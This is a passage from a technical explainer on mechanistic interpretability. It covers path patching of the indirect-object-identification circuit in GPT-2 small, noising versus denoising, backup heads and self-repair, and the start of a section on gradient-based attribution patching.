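To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and applied a head's value and output matrices to it, as if the head attended only to that name. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the same name was among the top five. Each of the three name movers passed this check for over 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence because it comes from the weights and doesn't depend on the patching experiment used to find the heads.

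The negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the sign of their output is reversed, they copy the name 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which lowers its loss when its prediction is wrong.

#### Heads that steer the name movers

A name mover copies whatever it attends to, so it gives the right answer only if it attends to the right name. The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" can't carry information about which name is right, because both words come before "John" is repeated. That information has to arrive through the query at the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues patched the route from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition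 heads therefore suppress attention to the subject (the "S" in their name).

They could do this by passing on the subject's name or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the heads' output from sentences in which one or both had changed. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" in the first clause, for example, changes the position of the first "John" but not the name of the subject. These experiments used ordinary patching of all four heads together, because later name movers also depend on earlier ones and path patching would leave that out. The resulting logit differences were:

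| Name carried by the patched activity | Original position | Exchanged position |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position clearly matters more than the name. Exchanging the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while exchanging the name lowers it by about 2. With both exchanged, the logit difference favours "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Wang and colleagues summarise the six results as 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 or −1 for the position and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the name. The formula falls slightly below all six measurements because it lacks a small constant.

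The position appears to be relative. Patching from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John" barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57.

#### Heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", yet their output contains the position of the first. Other heads must have brought that information to the second "John". Wang and colleagues found four such heads by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values.

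Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the usual pattern of an induction head, which predicts B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. An induction head relies on a previous-token head, which here records at "went" that the word before it was "John". As expected, path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token.

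Wang and colleagues then ran the model on 100 random tokens repeated once, to remove the influence of grammar and names. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five at attending to the token after that copy. The fuzzy head 0.10 did not stand out on this test.

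If the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal, changing that signal in their output should have nearly the same effect as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences with a different position produced at least 88% of the drop seen when the signal was changed in the S-inhibition heads, while patching from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8%.

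The account of these early heads is less complete than that of the name movers. Wang and colleagues didn't check the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads compare tokens and copy positions. Induction heads usually predict the next word, but here they supply a position, and Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how.

Among the fuzzy heads, head 0.10 supports the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' keys, while heads 0.1 and 3.0 work against it on that route. But 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the values, so a single score for either head would add opposing effects together.

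### From one route to a set of routes

Wang and colleagues patched one route at a time and looked for a change. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) reversed the test in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They start with a hypothesis that lists all the routes that matter for a behaviour. They patch every other route at once, and if the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

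The difficulty is that routes share components. Take a two-layer network in which each layer adds its output to a running sum:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The output of f₀ goes both to f₁ and straight to the final sum, so patching f₀ changes both routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by copying every shared part until each route has its own copy of the input:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

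If all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. Setting x₃ to a counterfactual input and leaving the other three unchanged tests the hypothesis that f₁ does not use f₀'s output.

Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², the original input is 1, and the counterfactual input is 0. The original output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x₃ alone gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the hypothesis is wrong. Patching f₀ in the ordinary way would also change x₁ and give 2.

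To measure how wrong a hypothesis is, they use two averages over pairs of inputs. The average unexplained effect is the mean distance between the original output and the output with all supposedly unimportant routes patched. The average total effect is the mean distance when every route is patched. Then

proportion explained = 1 − average unexplained effect / average total effect

In the example, the unexplained effect is 8 and the total effect is 12, so the hypothesis explains a third of the behaviour. The proportion explained can be negative, because patching some routes can disturb the output more than patching all of them. Measuring effects as distances prevents increases on some inputs from cancelling decreases on others, as they can in an average logit difference.

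All the unimportant routes receive the same counterfactual input. If they received different ones, a later layer might combine them into an internal state that no real input would produce. With this choice, the patched output corresponds to what Pearl called a path-specific effect.

### Testing the standard account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head should raise the logit of "athan". In the simplest account, proposed by Elhage and colleagues, the head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the previous-token head, and its value only on the token being copied.

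They had used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. They then measured how patching changed the model's loss on 100,000 passages of ordinary text. The loss penalizes the model for giving the actual next token a low probability. On this scale, 0% is as inaccurate as assuming that the two induction heads do nothing.

Taken one at a time, the assumptions about the value, query and key explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%. All three together explained only 28.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then revised the hypothesis in three steps:

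| Version | Main change | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | — | 28.2% |
| Positional | Add routes in which a first-layer head processes a token at its own position | 48.6% |
| Long | Let queries and keys use the last few tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Final | Let the keys of head 1.5 use the token at their own position by any route | 73.5% |

A hypothesis that lists every route scores 100% by definition, so the useful information is which additions raised the percentage. The positional revision raised it to 86.2% for the value and 72.6% for the query, but only to 55.8% for the key, which suggested that the keys also used earlier tokens. Another first-layer head, 0.6, does attend to several recent tokens, so the model can match a longer sequence before copying what followed it.

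The last revision came from examining individual words. One passage mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk", as induction would suggest. The patched model, which was worse at induction, gave "Jazz" a higher probability than the original did. But it was worse at predicting the second "Newport" and other words that had already appeared. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 also has a simpler behavior they call parroting, in which it raises the probability of earlier words regardless of what came before them.

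The exact percentages are uncertain. For the long version, the paper reports that 55.2% of the effect is explained, but its average unexplained effect of 0.244 and total of 0.432 imply 44%. Still, the initial result is well below either figure. The two-head mechanism may be real, but it poorly summarizes what these heads do on ordinary text.

A second test used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model usually continues with a larger number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaced the number in the altered prompt and left all MLPs intact. A hypothesis that included only heads 8.8 and 9.1 explained 72.8% of the effect, and one with eight heads explained 98.0%. These heads are enough to reproduce most of the behaviour on such prompts, but others may do the same work in parallel. If the answer depends on the majority output of several identical heads,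 a hypothesis that includes any majority of them will pass the test.

### What path patching costs

Each sender needs up to two extra runs per pair of prompts. A sweep over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small with 200 pairs therefore takes up to 57,600 runs, and each new set of receivers needs another sweep. Testing every complete route is infeasible because a route can pass through one of 12 heads or none in each of 12 layers, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes before counting MLPs or separating queries, keys and values. Working backward avoids this, but the researcher has to decide at each step which effects are large enough to follow.

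Some methods automate that decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one called ACDC, which works backward from the output and patches one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Otherwise, it keeps the connection and continues to the components that feed into it.

In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of heads to search by first discarding those that looked unimportant according to their weights and activity, including how much that activity differed between clean and corrupted prompts. This removed 56% of heads on average, and path patching the rest took 60–93% less computation than path patching the whole model. On the IOI task, the faster method recovered 18 of the 21 heads that full path patching had selected in GPT-2 small, but only 92 of 193 in GPT-2 large.

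The 193 heads make up more than a quarter of the model's heads, too many for anyone to give each one a role as Wang and colleagues did for 26. Some may be included only because Andersen and colleagues selected heads automatically with a statistical cutoff. Even so, the result suggests that tracing routes in a larger model won't necessarily lead to a circuit that people can understand.

Path patching also doesn't help if the clean and corrupted inputs produce nearly the same output. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it on a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The mean logit difference was 0.021 on the clean inputs and higher, at 0.089, on the corrupted ones. The paper measures direct effects as fractions of this 0.068 gap, so one head's reported direct effect of 0.71 is a change of only about 0.05 in the logit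 difference. This is weak evidence for the role that the paper gives the head.

### Choosing which heads to keep

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used path patching in *HydraHead* because they wanted to replace standard attention in most heads of Qwen3-1.7B with a mechanism that needs less computation, while keeping the model's ability to find a specific fact in a long document. Standard attention needs a lot of computation on long texts because every token can attend to all earlier ones.

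One study first patched each head while freezing the attention outputs downstream, to measure the head's direct effect on the answer. It then traced the heads that fed into the important ones and stopped finding new contributions after about two rounds. Only 29 of the 448 heads (6.5%) mattered much for retrieval, and they were scattered across many layers. The ranking of heads was stable with about six examples. Disabling the highest-ranked heads made retrieval collapse, while disabling the same number of random heads did far less damage.

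Tan and colleagues then kept standard attention in a quarter of the heads and retrained the model. On the simpler retrieval tests, within the text length the original model was built for, accuracy was 98.7% when they chose the heads by causal score, 85.6% when they kept the same share of heads in every layer, and 59.4% when they chose heads at random across the model. This supports the ranking, since the retrained models differed only in which heads kept standard attention. It is weak evidence about the heads' individual roles, because the final score is the larger of a head's direct effect and its effect through other heads.

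### What happens to the MLPs

Wang and colleagues' version of path patching treats the MLPs as part of the paths between heads. The MLPs are recomputed during run 3 and can transform the sender's signal, but they don't appear in the finished circuit. This simplification was reasonable for IOI, where information has to move between positions and only heads can move it, but it omits the MLPs' contribution to the task. Disabling the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Disabling any other single MLP had little effect, but disabling all of the others together reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

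A researcher defines the route by choosing what to freeze, and freezing whole head outputs is only one option. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes an experiment that freezes only the attention weights, so the heads attend to the same positions but can carry different information from them. Patching a model's whole internal state still had 90% of its usual effect, so most of the effect came from what the heads carried rather than from a change in where they attended.

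In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) included MLPs by tracing the routes of single MLP neurons. They studied how language models learn to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They used Pythia checkpoints from different stages of training, mainly those of the 16-layer pythia-1b.

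The model learned the task within the first 2% of training. It chose the right verb for both sentences of a pair 99.0% of the time at that point and 94.8% at the end of training, but the information about singular or plural moved to a different head. Yao and colleagues measured two percentages for each head and used the lower one as its score. The first was how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared when they replaced the head's output with its average. The second was how far the preference moved towards the other verb when they patched in the head's output from the other sentence.

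| Training step | Head 13.7 | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.5% | 51.2% | 24.2% |
| 18,000 | 41.1% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| 143,000 (end) | 67.1% | 3.9% | 14.2% |

These scores don't show whether the same neurons supplied both heads. To find out, Yao and colleagues patched a neuron and measured the effect, then patched it again while a particular head still read the original value from that position. They attributed the drop in the effect to the route through that head. For neurons after the head, they patched the head and restored the neuron instead. Early in training, most of the important neurons worked through head 15.7. By the end, neurons both before and after the head mostly used 13.7.

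Wang and colleagues let a signal through on one route and blocked the rest, whereas Yao and colleagues blocked one route and left the rest open. If a neuron could affect the output equally well through either of two heads, blocking one alone might change little. Yao and colleagues would still detect such a neuron, because they blocked both heads together when testing whether a neuron used either route. Their method misses any influence on where a head attends, because it holds only the value fixed.

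For the fully trained model, they reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and head 13.7. Ten neurons act at the subject, before the head, and eight act at the end of the phrase, after it. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average removed 78% of the preference for the right verb, and patching it from the other sentence moved the preference 83% of the way. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%, so the circuit isn't specific to the templates they found it in. But it failed when they added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

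Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand, and they don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism. It describes the main route, but head 15.2 and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. The researchers left out the first MLP because disabling it at the subject severely damaged the model's predictions. They suspect that this MLP constructs the singular or plural signal.

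## Necessity, sufficiency and heads that compensate for one another

A researcher can patch a head in two directions. Vig and colleagues inserted activity from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, while Zhang and Nanda restored clean activity in a corrupted run. Patching in the two directions can produce very different rankings of the same heads, and each direction misses some heads that matter.

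### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for putting a head's activity from a corrupted run into a clean run, which tests whether the head's clean activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They use "denoising" for putting its clean activity into a corrupted run, which tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

To see how the two are related, let Y(x, m) be the metric when the model processes prompt x while one head has the value m. Let c be the clean prompt, k the corrupted one, and M_c and M_k the head's own activity on each. With the clean prompt as the original, noising gives Pearl's natural indirect effect, Y(c, M_k) − Y(c, M_c). Denoising moves it from Y(k, M_k) to Y(k, M_c). Subtracting and adding Y(c, M_c) gives

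Y(k, M_c) − Y(k, M_k) = [Y(k, M_c) − Y(c, M_c)] − [Y(k, M_k) − Y(c, M_c)]

The first bracket is the natural direct effect and the second is the total effect. (If the corrupted prompt counts as the original instead, denoising gives the natural indirect effect.)

The loss from noising and the gain from denoising differ by

loss − gain = Y(c, M_c) − Y(c, M_k) − Y(k, M_c) + Y(k, M_k)

This is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network. It is zero only if the head's clean activity adds the same amount whichever prompt the rest of the network is processing. Vig and colleagues checked for this interaction by plotting one change against the other, and found a slope of 1.04.

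The difference between a head's denoising and noising effects can be very large. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured it for every head in GPT-2 small in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, using 1,000 IOI sentences and corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Denoising name mover head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest gain of any head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, ranking twelfth.

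Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves the rest of the residual stream, and how sharply the later layers curve between these states. The two rankings of heads are therefore similar when the prompts are similar. Their correlation was 0.996 on a subject-verb task that changes one word between singular and plural. With three unrelated names in the IOI task, it was 0.51, and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

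### Two toy circuits

Suppose heads A and B feed a component that either produces the behaviour (output 1) or doesn't (output 0). In an OR circuit, the component produces the behaviour if at least one head has clean activity. In an AND circuit, both heads must have clean activity. In an additive circuit, each head with clean activity adds 0.5 to the output.

| Circuit | Noise A | Noise A and B | Denoise A | Denoise A and B |
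|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |

In the OR circuit, noising A changes nothing because B still works, while denoising A restores the whole behaviour. The formula gives the same result for denoising, since the natural direct effect minus the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In the AND circuit, noising either head destroys the behaviour, and denoising either one alone does nothing. A researcher who only noises heads one at a time will therefore miss both heads of the OR circuit, and one who only denoises them one at a time will miss both heads of the AND circuit.

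The IOI circuit contains both patterns. Its nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect the repeated name or help other heads detect it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that all nine ranked among the top 26 heads by noising, but only one did by denoising. This is probably because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so the name movers can't copy the right name even when the signal about which name to avoid is restored. Four heads that copy names showed the reverse pattern, ranking between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising.

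### Necessary and sufficient for what?

A component is necessary or sufficient only relative to a pair of prompts, since patching can't detect a component that does the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The model may need a component that makes it answer with a country, yet noising that component with its activation from the other prompt will have no effect.

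Sufficiency depends on everything the corrupted run still supplies. If denoising a head restores "Germany", the head is sufficient only in combination with all the processing that the Biden prompt also triggers.

A patched activation also carries the results of earlier processing. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the completion depends on the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head. Denoising the head alone fails, because the word in place of "Peace" is still wrong. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit,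 a set of points through which all the relevant information passes, and may leave out everything before it.

Necessity is also conditional, because noising a head tests whether the model needs it while every other head is still available. In the OR circuit, neither head is necessary on its own, but the model needs at least one of them.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known ones at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with those heads still knocked out, and gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the answer.

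The eight heads differed from one another before the knockout. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these heads keep the behaviour going. On its prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the name movers were removed but the backups were held at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response is therefore part of the reason that removing the name movers lowers the logit difference so little.

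However, "backup" is a misleading name for some of the heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised single heads with the name movers intact and again with them knocked out. For three of the four heads that resemble name movers, the effect hardly changed, so these heads were not compensating for the loss. Head 10.2 fits the name better, since its contribution to the right answer rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The contribution of head 11.2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, and that of the negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the model's resilience thus comes from heads that stop counting against the right answer.

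### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

If heads can replace one another, a circuit that performs the task may still omit much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for this. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when they knock out everything outside the circuit C, and let M be the whole model. For a set of heads K within the circuit and a single head v,

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

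incompleteness = |F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

minimality score = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

A faithful circuit performs about as well as the model. A complete circuit also responds like the model when any set K of the circuit's heads is removed from both, so its incompleteness should be small for every K. In a minimal circuit every head matters, so for each head v, some K should give a high minimality score.

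The OR circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit that contains only head A is perfectly faithful. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, while the model still works because it has B.

The 26-head IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46 on a logit difference of 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. Completeness is much harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups such as the name movers, and all gave low incompleteness. They then built subsets one head at a time, each time choosing the head that most increased the incompleteness, and found scores of up to 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups in ways that Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret. For minimality, they found a suitable K for every head,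 though some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers, among others, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole groups showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so the extra heads in the full circuit do capture part of how the model works. But both circuits did about equally badly under the adversarial search. The full circuit's 26 heads therefore explain well how GPT-2 small normally does the task, but they don't reliably predict what it does when arbitrary heads are knocked out.

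An experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues shows how strongly the rest of the model depends on the circuit. Noising the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help with the task when the circuit is intact, adding 1.44 to the logit difference, but push the model towards the wrong name by 1.08 when the circuit is noised.

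### The Hydra effect

Backup heads might have been specific to one small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer at the last position with its output on other prompts. Before and after the replacement, they measured every layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.

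For most prompts and layers, the full effect of such damage was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the damage may also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues replaced attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

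"The Hydra Effect" describes a second kind of compensation in the late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the answer that the attention layers promote. When an attention layer stops promoting the answer, these "erasure" MLPs lower it less. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

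### Self-repair of single heads

Replacing a whole layer disrupts a model severely, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) used up to a million tokens of ordinary training text per model and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If replacing a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

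Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on the tokens where they had the largest direct effects. But the repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, and the model predicted the token better without the head.

Some self-repair even occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no other head or MLP comes afterwards to compensate. The cause is the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S proportional to the stream's length. A useful head often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The layer norm then divides by a smaller factor S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

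change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With invented numbers, suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, although no other component has responded to the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough because it depends on how one handles extreme values.

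They also traced the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen to small sets of neurons. In their example, a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that did this varied between prompts.

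### Taking over or letting go

Comparing noising with denoising can reveal true backup, but not erasure. In the erasure example, noising the head lowers the logit by 0.3x and denoising it raises the logit by 0.3x, so the two results agree, but both understate the head's direct effect of x. A true backup acts only when the first head is silent, so noising the first head has no effect, while denoising it produces the full effect.

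Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair is erasure. They studied how four models with 7–9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. A component's contribution should stay flat up to some point and then rise if the component responds only to a failure, but change steadily if it always opposes the neurons.

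The changes were close to linear, and straight lines also predicted the results at intermediate steps reasonably well. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were "counterweights", which opposed the neurons' signal. Ahmad and colleagues had picked the 81 because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not be typical. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

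Layer-norm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure was 30%, but the two figures measure different things and come from different interventions. Setting one or two neurons to their values on a matched statement probably changes the length of the residual stream less than replacing a head with its output on unrelated text.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that reduced suppression explains only part of the compensation. Removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from heads that stopped suppressing the answer, 0.51 from a net increase in the contributions of other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from the final normalisation. Compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M when the retrieval heads' weights were stored at low precision, so it can occur without deleting heads.

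### Does dropout cause it?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so trains it to tolerate failures. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in the Chinchilla model, which DeepMind trained without dropout. This is strong evidence against dropout as a general explanation, but it doesn't fully disprove the hypothesis, as McGrath and colleagues say it does, because dropout may still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small. Testing this would require comparing two models that differ only in whether their training used dropout.

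The opposite may hold for one type of compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without any intervention. The correction grows with the previous layer's contribution, so weakening that contribution should also weaken the correction. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively attribute the pattern's absence in the other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, to dropout, but with only two such families, some other shared feature could just as well be responsible.

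If self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, it is unclear why a model would learn to handle damage that it never meets in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have an effect similar to dropout. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain. A later head can then do a job simply because an earlier one hasn't done it yet. In support, they report that backup name movers start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, which counts against the hypothesis. Standing counterweights and layer-norm rescaling don't need such an explanation, because neither has to have developed as protection against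 damage.

### What a low score leaves open

A low score from patching a single head doesn't show that the head is uninvolved. Other heads may have made up for its loss, or it may be a backup that matters only when something else fails. Gong and colleagues proved that any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model can miss such a backup. Until something else fails, a fully dormant backup can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same zero effect when removed as an irrelevant head.

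Compensation is less of a problem for the most important heads. If it hides 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% may still stand out. Rushing and Nanda make this point about finding circuits, where a researcher mainly needs to know whether a head belongs to the circuit. Heads near the cutoff are at greater risk of being missed, particularly since the amount of compensation varies between heads.

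Patching in both directions is the simplest remedy. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined noising and denoising in three automated circuit-finding methods. They classified a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did. In the IOI task, OR connections to a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. Removing the circuits found with both directions damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the circuits found with both were more complete. However, the labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If one search keeps more than the other, some additive connections will be mislabeled as AND or OR. Denoising also can't reveal a dormant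 backup head, because the head's clean activity contains nothing to restore.

Finding dormant backups requires patching heads jointly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Gong and colleagues start with a set of heads already known to matter, remove it, and measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. With the three name movers as the starting set, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. Starting with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

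The method worked less well elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four groups of heads, its scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. To use the method, a researcher also has to know the main heads beforehand.

Direct-effect measures exclude compensation by other heads. A researcher can compute what a head's output adds to the logits, or use path patching to freeze the later heads so that they can't respond. Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching, freezing the layer norm or avoiding zero ablation for a different reason, to keep the model's internal states closer to those in normal use. Direct-effect measures would identify head 9.9 as important even though noising it has little effect. But they assign no importance to a dormant backup head, and they overstate the importance of a head whose output later layers mostly erase. They also miss heads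 that work through others, such as the S-inhibition heads.

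## Attribution patching: estimating every head's effect from gradients

Patching every head in GPT-2 small takes only 144 runs per prompt, but it takes more to patch each head at each position, separate its queries, keys and values, or test connections between heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model processing 1,024 tokens, so patching each activation once for a single pair of prompts would take 2.7 billion runs.

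Attribution patching estimates every head's effect at once. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find candidates for activation patching. It assumes that the metric changes in proportion to the size of the patch, and most of its errors occur where that assumption fails.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Let f(a) be the metric as a function of one activation a, such as a head's output. The prompt stays the same and all later layers recompute. Denoising the head changes a from its corrupted value to its clean one, so

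true effect = f(a_clean) − f(a_corrupted)

If f is nearly a straight line between these two values, its slope at the starting point is enough to estimate the effect:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇f(a_corrupted)

The gradient ∇f gives the change in the metric per unit of change in each coordinate of a. The dot product multiplies each coordinate's change by its gradient and adds the results. Suppose a head's output has two coordinates and changes from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.4, 0.2), while the gradient is (2, −1). The estimate is 0.4 × 2 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 1.1. If the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, the score is 1.1 / 6 ≈ 0.18. To estimate noising, the researcher takes the gradient in the clean run and reverses the subtraction.

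Backpropagation computes the gradient for every activation in the model in one backward pass. It starts at the output and works backward, using the derivatives at each layer to compute those at the layer before. Training uses the same procedure to update the weights, but attribution patching keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradients with respect to the activations. The clean and corrupted runs supply the activation differences, so estimating every head's effect takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The gradient covers every route from the activation to the output, including routes through later heads, so the result estimates the effect of ordinary patching and not just the head's direct effect.

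Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces compute 30,000-fold for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching every head at every position takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is equivalent to about four forward passes because a backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda acknowledges that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads position by position. The first step of that search takes 1,200 forward passes, about 300 times the compute of attribution patching.

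Within a layer, the estimates also add up, though real effects need not. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because part of an earlier head's effect passes through later layers.

### Why heads suit it better than residual streams

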